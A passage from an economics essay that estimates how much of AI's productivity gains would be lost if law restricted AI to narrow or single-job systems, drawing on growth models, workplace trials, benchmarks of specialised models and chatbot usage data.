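Acemoglu's 5% may well be too low now that coding agents can complete whole tasks. According to Fortune (2026), Erik Brynjolfsson estimates that American productivity grew by 2.7% in 2025, nearly double its recent average, though that doesn't show how much AI contributed.

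Acemoglu also told Lichtenberg that very large gains from automation would need "something close to AGI". If so, the gains he expects this decade might depend little on generality, while the larger gains he doubts might depend on it a great deal. One of the tools he most wants could be fairly narrow. It would reliably distil the best research in a field and let people question it, which sounds a lot like OpenEvidence.

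### Agents that can replace anyone

In Agent World, Sytsma errs in the other direction. Sytsma assumes that every agent is worth at least one average worker and that agents and people are perfect substitutes, so no job requires a person. Sytsma chose perfect substitution to get an upper bound and acknowledges that existing AI systems may be worth less than one worker each.

If work requires both agents and people, the number of people still limits growth. A law firm might have a thousand agents drafting contracts but still need a lawyer to approve each one. Sytsma also assumes that the agents are safe, that the transition causes no disruption, and that electricity shortages don't limit the number of agents.

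These assumptions also affect one of the report's conclusions about policy. In runs where agents made up at least 90% of researchers, Agent World's annual growth rate was more than 30 percentage points higher than Tool World's by 2045. In runs where they made up less than 25%, the advantage was small. Sytsma suggests that partial adoption may capture only a fraction of the benefits. But agents dominate research in the runs where they are cheap and plentiful. They also do much of the other work in those runs, so their high share of research could be more a sign of fast growth than its cause.

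Gwern (2019), in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, argues that agents would beat tools even without such generous assumptions, partly because a person who has to approve every step slows the work down. If human checks take up half the time, even an infinitely fast AI can only double the speed. People can also make the results worse. In chess tournaments where players could use computers, the human partner once helped, but by about 2007 human mistakes increasingly decided games.

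Gwern adds that acting helps an AI learn, because it can choose which data to study and which experiments to try. And an agent can always behave like a tool by only giving advice, so it should never be less capable than one.

In Sytsma's model, Tool World outgrew Agent World in about 2% of runs, where agents were few and inefficient. This can happen because the research equation for Agent World includes no AI tools for human researchers, though in reality they would presumably keep them.

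An agent isn't always the better choice, even when it is at least as capable. Gwern assumes that the agent can learn when not to act, and a wrong action can do far more damage than wrong advice. A company that is liable for the damage might sensibly keep a person in charge. Gwern accepts that regulation and fear of rare disasters could slow the adoption of agents, but expects the economic pressure to persist.

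### A comparison that changes two things at once

Gwern's examples, such as a program that trades shares in microseconds, are about autonomy, not generality. This table separates the two:

| | A person directs it | It acts on its own |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Narrow | AlphaFold | share-trading program, T-Tech's support bot |
| General | chatbot that drafts and explains | agent that can take over any office job |

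As Sytsma describes them, Tool World belongs in the top left cell and Agent World in the bottom right. Measuring the value of generality would require comparing the two rows at the same level of autonomy.

Like Aguirre's Tool AI, though, Tool World can include general systems, because the equations have no term for how many kinds of work a system can do. The result would be the same whether a researcher got a 50% boost from GPT-4 or from a program that only analyses proteins.

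The typical gap of 1.65 times is therefore not an estimate of what a narrow-systems regime would give up. It could overstate the loss, because such a regime might permit narrow agents that drive trucks or handle refunds, or understate it, because the regime would ban general chatbots that Sytsma's Tool World can include.

Other growth forecasts have the same limitation. AI Frontiers attributes the wide range of forecasts to disagreements about which tasks AI can do, how quickly institutions will adopt it, and whether it can automate research. Only the first disagreement is mainly about breadth, and a collection of narrow systems might still cover many of the tasks.

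*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* surveyed academic economists, employees of AI companies, policy researchers, skilled forecasters and the public. The median respondent in every group expected GDP to grow by 2.5% a year, compared with 2.0% in a typical official or private medium-run forecast. Their forecast is much closer to Tool World than to Agent World, although they also expected substantial advances in AI by 2030.

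### What safety would have to be worth

Sytsma also estimates how large the benefits of Tool World that the model leaves out, such as safety, would have to be to justify staying with tools. For a government with little aversion to risk, they would have to be worth 2.8 times 2025 GDP. The figure falls to 1.2 times if the government is strongly risk-averse, because such a government gives less weight to the few runs in which Agent World becomes extremely rich. Both figures are one-off sums covering the whole period to 2045, with future output discounted at 8% a year.

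Sytsma considers this a fairly low bar, since preventing human extinction would be worth far more. A rough calculation supports that view. In the least cautious case, the planner values outcomes by the square root of output, and Agent World's output through 2045 is worth 23% more than Tool World's. A 10% chance of losing all of Agent World's output would cancel that advantage, since 0.9² × 1.23 is about 1. A more cautious planner would tolerate less risk, and the calculation leaves out the value of lost lives.

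If the difference in growth continues after 2045, Sytsma estimates that the required benefits rise to between 2.4 and 7.7 times GDP. They would be smaller if Tool World included everyday productivity gains. In either case, they are the benefits needed to offset the loss of autonomous agents, which a country could give up while keeping general chatbots.

### What happens when AI becomes less uneven

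*The Turing Valley*, a 2024 paper by Enrique Ide and Eduard Talamàs (revised July 2026), presents a model that does vary AI's breadth. In the model, solving a problem takes two kinds of knowledge, and AI is better than people at one and worse at the other. The AI tries each problem first and passes the ones it can't solve to a person. Making AI more general means improving it where it is weak.

One might expect this to reduce wages, since AI would then need less help. But some of the problems that AI passes on are too hard for people as well, and they waste people's time. Suppose AI solves 40 problems out of 100. Of the other 60, people can solve 30, so they succeed half the time. In this model, wages depend on that success rate. Now AI improves and solves 20 more problems:

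| Of the 20 newly solved problems | Problems still passed to people | Solved by people | Success rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 were ones people could solve | 40 | 25 | 62.5% |
| 15 were ones people could solve | 40 | 15 | 37.5% |

Wages rise in the first case and fall in the second. They can go either way only if people and AI cannot combine partial solutions. If they can combine them perfectly, a person was already helping to solve every problem that AI newly solves, so wages always fall.

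In the January 2026 draft, Ide and Talamàs showed that more capable AI always increases total output, even when wages fall. They also treated autonomy separately from knowledge, since firms could use the same AI either as a "co-worker" that produces on its own or as a "co-pilot" that helps people. Their earlier paper, *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy* (2023), modeled only one kind of knowledge. In that model, the arrival of AI raised both output and total wages, but people who knew exactly as much as the AI were always worse off.

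A narrow-systems regime would therefore reduce output in this model, but workers might be better or worse off under it. The result assumes that computing power is plentiful. If it were scarce, the owners of the machines would get the gains from people and AI working together. Ide and Talamàs didn't fit the model to data, so the model doesn't provide a figure to replace Sytsma's.

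## Comparing the cases and estimating the share lost

No growth model isolates the value of generality, so an estimate has to start from individual uses of AI. The last two columns of this table give a rough judgement of how much of each gain would remain with the best narrow substitute. The second-to-last column allows substitutes that contain a general model or are derived from one, and the last column excludes them.

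| Use | What people had | How it was narrow | Measured gain | Kept with a general model inside or underneath | Kept without one |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Short documents | ChatGPT | not narrow | 40% less time, 18% higher grades | nearly all | little |
| Consulting project | GPT-4 | not narrow | 25% faster, 32% higher quality | most, if one product covers the whole project | very little |
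| Office work | Microsoft 365 Copilot | not narrow | 1.3 fewer hours of email a week | most | little |
| Customer support | tuned GPT-3 | by adaptation | 15% more problems solved per hour | all | 64% to 74% on one simple subject |
| Programming | GitHub Copilot | by adaptation | 26% more tasks completed | nearly all on easier tests, about half on the hardest | good code completion, probably poor agents |
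| Investment research | general models with finance tools | not narrow | no measure of time saved | probably most | simple questions only |
| Medical questions | OpenEvidence | by adaptation | no measure of time saved | probably all | unknown |
| Translation on eBay | eBay's own program | by training | 10.9% more exports | all | all |
| Protein shapes | AlphaFold | by training | 16% to 25% more research on newly covered proteins | all | all |

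Two of the best-measured gains, in support and programming, came from products that were already narrow. Expecting most benefits to survive therefore seems reasonable if narrow products can contain general models or be derived from them. Without general models, the substitutes work well only where requests are simple or the answer has a fixed form. Most entries in the last two columns are judgements, though, because hardly anyone has tested the substitutes on real work.

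### Trials with a third group

To measure the value of generality, a trial needs one group with a general assistant, one with a narrow tool and one with neither. The writing, consulting, office and programming trials had no group with a narrow tool, but a law trial had one.

*AI-Powered Lawyering* reports a study led by Daniel Schwarcz of the University of Minnesota and Sam Manning of the Centre for the Governance of AI. In the study, 127 law students did six realistic assignments without AI, with OpenAI's general reasoning model o1-preview, or with Vincent AI, a legal assistant that looks up relevant sources before it answers. Both tools improved the quality of the work on four of the six assignments, according to LawNext's *Another new study of legal AI shows some models can significantly improve* (2025). Productivity rose on five, by about 38% to 115% with Vincent AI and 34% to 140% with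 o1-preview.

The legal tool's smallest gain was slightly larger than the general model's smallest, and its largest was 82% of the general model's largest, though these figures may come from different assignments. According to vLex's *Ready for Primetime* (2025), Vincent AI also made up fewer facts than either o1-preview or the students, but vLex sells Vincent AI.

*The Impact of Specialized AI tools for Lawyering Tasks* (Barry, 2024), the trial's registration, states that Vincent AI ran on GPT-4o, a general model. The result therefore shows that confining a general model to one field can preserve most of the gain, but not what a legal tool without a general model would achieve. The two tools also had different base models, and the legal sources may have made up for weaker reasoning in GPT-4o.

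T-Tech's customer-support trial did include a system with no general model, the company's old bot. But the trial covered one simple subject, and the bots replaced workers instead of helping them. For work that people do themselves, no trial seems to have compared a general assistant with a tool that has no general model. This is the main gap in the evidence, and it would be hard to fill because somebody would first have to build, say, a writing assistant trained only on business documents, and few companies would pay for one while they can buy ChatGPT.

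### Specialised models in science and teaching

Tests in two more fields fit the pattern from programming, finance and medicine, where specialised training helped less than a better base model. *Science Edge Evaluation* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes SEE, a set of 1,116 questions about experiments in chemistry, biology and materials science. Each question comes with evidence such as a microscope image or a spectrum. Four science-specialised models averaged 25.0%, compared with 37.3% for 24 general ones. The best general model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored 54.9%.

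The ratio of the specialists' score to the general models' (25.0 / 37.3 = 67%) overstates how much of the general models' ability the specialists keep, because models can evidently answer a fair number of the questions from the text alone. When the researchers removed the images, accuracy fell by an average of 14.5 points across all 28 models, to about 21%, which is not far below the specialists' 25.0%.

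The gap also doesn't prove that specialisation does harm. All four specialists belong to the Intern family, and Han and colleagues warn that the comparison doesn't separate specialisation from differences in size or training. Breadth may matter on this test because some questions span several disciplines, and a chemistry model would presumably struggle with a question that is half biology. Models averaged 38.6% on questions within one discipline and 32.0% on questions that spanned several, but the questions that span disciplines may just be harder.

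In teaching, the gap is smaller. *ELBench* (Jiang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested seven general models and two education models built from a large general base. On practical tasks such as planning lessons and tutoring a simulated student, the education models scored 87.5 and 87.3 out of 100. The general models averaged 89.1, and the best of them scored 94.6. There were only 45 practical tasks, so this small gap could easily be chance. On judgement about what would help a pupil most, the education models came last, with 65.9 and 65.2 against an average of 72.8.

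Jiang and colleagues suggest that specialised training gives the most lasting advantage where answers are easy to check, as in mathematics, code and clinical diagnosis. There is no agreed way to score good educational judgement, so developers have no clear target to train on. Much teaching material is also public, and general models have probably learned from it already. The education models lost whatever lead they had within months, as general models improved through ordinary updates. The advantage of OpenAI's o1-ioi, a model specialised for programming contests, was similarly brief.

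### How widely people spread their use

A few narrow products could replace chatbots if people used chatbots for only a few things, which almost seems to be the case when use is grouped by broad topic. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) found that practical guidance, seeking information and writing made up nearly 80% of conversations on consumer accounts. The blog post *How people use ChatGPT, for work and not* (2025) reports that about 40% of messages about work concerned writing, 24% practical guidance and just over 10% technical help.

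But a topic like practical guidance covers several tasks, including tutoring, fitness advice and thinking up ideas. *Learning curves* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the ten most common tasks made up only 19% of conversations on Claude.ai in February 2026, down from 24% three months earlier. Ten perfect single-task tools would therefore cover less than a fifth of what people do there. This slightly overstates how hard it would be to replace Claude with narrow tools, because one coding tool could cover many of the listed tasks, and 35% of the conversations involved computing or mathematics.

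Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026) sorts what Claude produces into more than 30 types. Documents and reports are the most common type in work conversations, at 20%, so a product that wrote only those would miss the other 80%. Explanations (9%) and draft emails (7%) come next.

*Work at the Frontier*, an OpenAI report by Chin and Richmond (2026), provides the most direct evidence on generality. They analysed more than 800,000 work messages from American ChatGPT users in eight groups of occupations, using an AI classifier to match each message to the kind of job it belongs to.

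| Kind of task | Share of work messages |
| --- | --- |
| Common to many occupations, such as writing emails | 61.5% |
| Belongs to the user's own occupation | 21.8% |
| Belongs to another occupation | 16.8% |

A salesperson might analyse customer data, for example, or a marketer might fix a website. An assistant that handled common office tasks and the user's own occupation would cover about 83% of these messages. The loss would vary by occupation and workspace size. Tasks from other occupations made up 35.2% of designers' messages but only 18.5% of engineers'. Among people with typical usage, they were somewhat more common in the smallest workspaces (18.9%) than in the largest (16.3%), perhaps because a small firm has no specialist to ask.

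All these figures count messages or conversations, so a message that saves three hours counts the same as one that saves a minute. OpenAI's GDPval uses valuable tasks but doesn't measure how often people ask for such work.

### What a narrow system costs to build

A general model can attempt a new task as soon as somebody describes it, while a narrow system needs development work first. Brookings' *The last mile problem in AI* summarises research by Svanberg and colleagues on when that work is worth paying for. They identified 414 work tasks that computer vision could take over, estimated how accurate a system would have to be, and compared its cost with the wages it would save.

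One example is a small bakery with five bakers, each paid $48,000 a year. Checking the quality of ingredients takes about 6% of their time:

5 × $48,000 × 0.06 = $14,400 a year

No bakery would commission a vision system to save so little. If a system cost $1 million a year to build and run, about 70 such bakeries would have to share it to break even.

The researchers found that only 23% of the pay for vision tasks was for work worth automating. Even a firm with 5,000 employees could profitably automate less than a tenth of its own vision work. But if suppliers sold each system to a whole industry at competitive prices, the 23% would rise to as much as 88%.

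A narrow product can therefore partly make up for its limited use by selling to many customers, such as the thousands of bakeries that check the same ingredients. Rare jobs like the choir's seating plan have too few customers for this to work.

These estimates apply to systems that replace workers on a task, and they use costs from before chatbots could interpret photographs well. A baker can now send a photo of the flour to a general model for almost nothing, though the answer may not be reliable enough to act on. The systems in the study were also general vision models adapted to narrow tasks, and they would presumably have cost more to build from scratch.

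### The case for small models

People who favour small specialised models would say that all this exaggerates the need for breadth. Companies care most about work they repeat thousands of times, and a small model can be good enough for that work and much cheaper. In *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* (2025), NVIDIA researchers argue that AI agents spend most of their time on a few simple, repetitive operations. They estimate that a model with 7 billion parameters costs 10 to 30 times less to run than one with 70 to 175 billion. In three agent programs they examined, they thought small models could handle 40% to 70% of the requests sent to large ones.

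Several results from individual fields support them. T-Tech's tuned model and Cursor's Composer 2.5 both roughly matched GPT-5.5 at the tasks they were built for, and Composer was much cheaper. Automated use is also more repetitive than chat. The ten most common tasks made up 33% of requests from software that companies connect to Claude, and that share had been rising.

The argument seems right for a good deal of automated work. It is weaker for chat users, whose requests vary much more. Small models also aren't necessarily trained on one domain. The NVIDIA researchers want agents to keep a large general model for difficult requests, and they suggest training small models on records of what the large ones did. Many other small models are distilled from larger ones. The argument therefore supports letting developers adapt general models, but gives little reason to ban the ones they start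 from.

### Gains across the economy so far

Any share lost would come from a gain that is still small in national statistics. Many people now use AI, but few use it heavily. Baily, Byrne and colleagues cite a Gallup survey from late 2025 in *The Potential for Sustained Productivity Impetus from GenAI*, in which half of American workers had used AI at work but only 13% used it daily. According to the Census Bureau, about 17% of American firms were using AI in March 2026.

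Surveys find modest time savings. The economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming estimated that American users of generative AI saved 5.4% of their working hours in late 2024. Averaged over all workers, including those who didn't use it, the saving was 1.4%. In Denmark, Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard surveyed 25,000 workers in 11 occupations that chatbots were likely to affect, and linked the answers to official records. Users reported saving about 3% of their time. Humlum and Vestergaard found no significant effect on earnings or hours in the records for any occupation, and their estimates were precise enough to rule out all but small changes.

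People may have used the time they saved to work less hard, or to do more work for no extra pay. Reorganising a company also takes time. In interviews at 58 companies for Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026), people said the most valuable uses of AI often involved changing roles and workplaces to suit it. Employees who only add a chatbot to their old routine would miss those gains.

Projections are much higher than the savings so far. Anthropic's *Estimating AI productivity gains from Claude conversations* (2025) used Claude to estimate how long the tasks in 100,000 conversations would take with and without its help. The average was 90 minutes without AI and about 80% less with it. If everybody adopted such models, American productivity growth would rise by 1.8 percentage points a year for a decade, according to a summary by AI Native Landscape. Anthropic later reduced that figure to about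 1.0 to allow for tasks on which Claude fails, according to Gend's *ChatGPT, Claude and Productivity*. The estimates are weak evidence because Claude was judging its own usefulness, and they leave out the time people spend checking its work in other programs.

### An illustrative estimate

As an illustration, the calculation below applies the share-forfeited formula to work done with general assistants. The weights come from usage data, but the retained fractions are judgements based on the cases, and others could reasonably choose different ones.

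The weights are based on the mix of ChatGPT's work messages: 40% writing, 24% practical guidance, 10% technical help and 26% everything else, such as looking up facts. The table splits writing into translation, editing and other writing because translation is much easier to replace than the rest. David Deming, who also worked on the ChatGPT study, reports in *ChatGPT really does offer mundane …* that translation made up 4.5% of all messages, editing 10.6% and all writing 28.1%. If the proportions within writing are the same at work, translation gets a weight of 0.06, editing 0.15 and other writing 0.19.

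Each range below runs from a low to a high guess at the fraction of the gain that would survive.

| Use | Weight | General model confined to one job | Model adapted from a general base | System trained on one domain only |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Translation | 0.06 | 0.9–1.0 | 0.9–1.0 | 0.7–0.9 |
| Editing | 0.15 | 0.9–1.0 | 0.8–1.0 | 0.1–0.4 |
| Other writing | 0.19 | 0.7–0.9 | 0.6–0.9 | 0.0–0.2 |
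| Practical guidance | 0.24 | 0.5–0.9 | 0.4–0.8 | 0.0–0.2 |
| Technical help | 0.10 | 0.8–1.0 | 0.5–0.9 | 0.2–0.5 |
| Everything else | 0.26 | 0.6–0.9 | 0.5–0.9 | 0.1–0.5 |

Confinement should barely harm translation and editing, which are already single functions. It could harm guidance much more, because people ask about anything and won't buy a separate product for every subject. The low guess of 0.5 assumes they give up on about half of these questions or get worse answers.

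For adapted models, the range for technical help comes from Cognition's SWE-2 results on easier and harder coding tests. The other fractions are the same as under confinement or slightly lower, because adapted models tend to do worse on unfamiliar cases.

Among systems trained on one domain, translation programs do best, although they would do worse on long documents than eBay's program did on product titles. Grammar checkers provide part of the value of editing, and a model trained only on code could still complete code. Single-domain systems offer almost nothing for drafting and advice.

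Multiplying each weight by its fraction, in the order of the table, gives these sums:

| Rule | Guess | Share kept | Share forfeited |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Confined to one job | low | 0.054 + 0.135 + 0.133 + 0.120 + 0.080 + 0.156 = 0.678 | 32% |
| Confined to one job | high | 0.060 + 0.150 + 0.171 + 0.216 + 0.100 + 0.234 = 0.931 | 7% |
| Adapted from a general base | low | 0.054 + 0.120 + 0.114 + 0.096 + 0.050 + 0.130 = 0.564 | 44% |
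| Adapted from a general base | high | 0.060 + 0.150 + 0.171 + 0.192 + 0.090 + 0.234 = 0.897 | 10% |
| Trained on one domain only | low | 0.042 + 0.015 + 0 + 0 + 0.020 + 0.026 = 0.103 | 90% |
| Trained on one domain only | high | 0.054 + 0.060 + 0.038 + 0.048 + 0.050 + 0.130 = 0.380 | 62% |

A law that confined general models to single-job products would therefore lose 7% to 32% of the gains, and one that allowed only adapted specialists would lose 10% to 44%. These ranges overlap too much to tell which of the two laws would lose more. A law that allowed only systems trained on one domain would lose 62% to 90%.

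In late 2024, AI was saving about 1.4% of American working hours. The strictest law would have eliminated savings equal to roughly 0.9% to 1.3% of working hours, and confinement 0.1% to 0.5%. If AI added one percentage point a year to productivity growth for a decade, productivity would end up about 10% higher than without it. The strictest law would then remove 6 to 9 of those 10 points, and confinement 1 to 3.

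### The assumptions that matter most

The legal definition of "narrow" affects the estimate far more than any other assumption. The midpoint of the estimated loss is about 20% if "narrow" means confinement and 76% if it means training on one domain, a difference of 56 points. Among individual uses, practical guidance has the largest effect under confinement, where moving it from its low to its high guess changes the result by 9.6 points (0.24 × 0.4).

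The choice of weights has little effect on the estimates. Technical help could deserve more than its 10% weight, because programmers may prefer other tools to ChatGPT. Software developers account for 19% of the gain in Anthropic's projection, and computing and mathematics account for 35% of Claude.ai conversations. Raising the weight of technical help to 35% and shrinking the others in proportion gives losses of 5% to 29% for confinement, 10% to 45% for adapted models and 59% to 87% for systems trained on one domain. All of these figures are within four percentage points of the originals.

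The definition of "one job" affects the estimate more. If a product could cover common office tasks and everything in the user's occupation, it would miss about 17% of the messages that Chin and Richmond studied, and the loss would be near the middle of the range for confinement. If regulators treated emails, summaries and schedules as separate jobs, people would need a separate product for each. Many would probably not bother, judging by how irregularly workers used Microsoft's Copilot, and the loss could exceed 32%.

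The choice of baseline also affects the estimated loss under the strictest law. The retained fractions are measured against having no AI, so they include the full value of translation programs and grammar checkers. But control groups in the trials could generally use such tools already, so the measured gains were additional to what those tools provided. Measured against the control groups, existing narrow tools would preserve none of the gain, and nearly all of it would be lost under the strictest law unless developers built much better narrow tools.

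The estimate covers only work, but 73% of ChatGPT messages in June 2025 were unrelated to work. More than 80% of Claude conversations that produce guidance, recipes or creative writing are personal. These personal uses hardly appear in GDP, and they look at least as hard to serve with narrow products as office work.

### If developers lose general models too

The calculation so far assumes that developers can build narrow systems as easily as they do now. But many developers use general models to prepare training data, as T-Tech did for its support model and Google DeepMind did for AlphaProof.

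Developers also rely on general models to write code. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) found in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that individual employees' output rose as they adopted new AI tools. By August 2026 the company's interactive AI agents were working six hours for every hour an employee worked. Anthropic is an extreme case, but companies that build weather models or translation programs also need programmers.

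Losing this help would raise the fixed cost of every new narrow system, so fewer would be worth building. The vision study suggests the number wouldn't collapse. It found that costs have to fall exponentially for the share of worthwhile tasks to rise linearly, so each doubling of costs should remove roughly the same number of percentage points.

If narrow systems kept a quarter less of the gain under the strictest law than in the calculation above, the share kept would fall from 10.3%–38.0% to 7.7%–28.5%, and the share lost would rise from 62%–90% to 72%–92%. A quarter is probably too large a reduction for translation programs, which already exist and would only improve more slowly, but it could be too small for fields where nobody has built a good narrow system yet.

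Confinement would cause much less trouble, because a coding agent is a single-job product and developers could keep using coding agents. They might still lose some training data if they could no longer use a general model to write or check examples.

For adapted models, the share lost depends on whether the law lets developers use the general base model in-house. If it doesn't, and their products keep a tenth less of the gain, the share lost rises from 10–44% to 19–49%. The low estimate nearly doubles because the products become slightly worse for every use. A government could avoid most of that loss by allowing in-house use, but then many companies would be running the models it meant to restrict.
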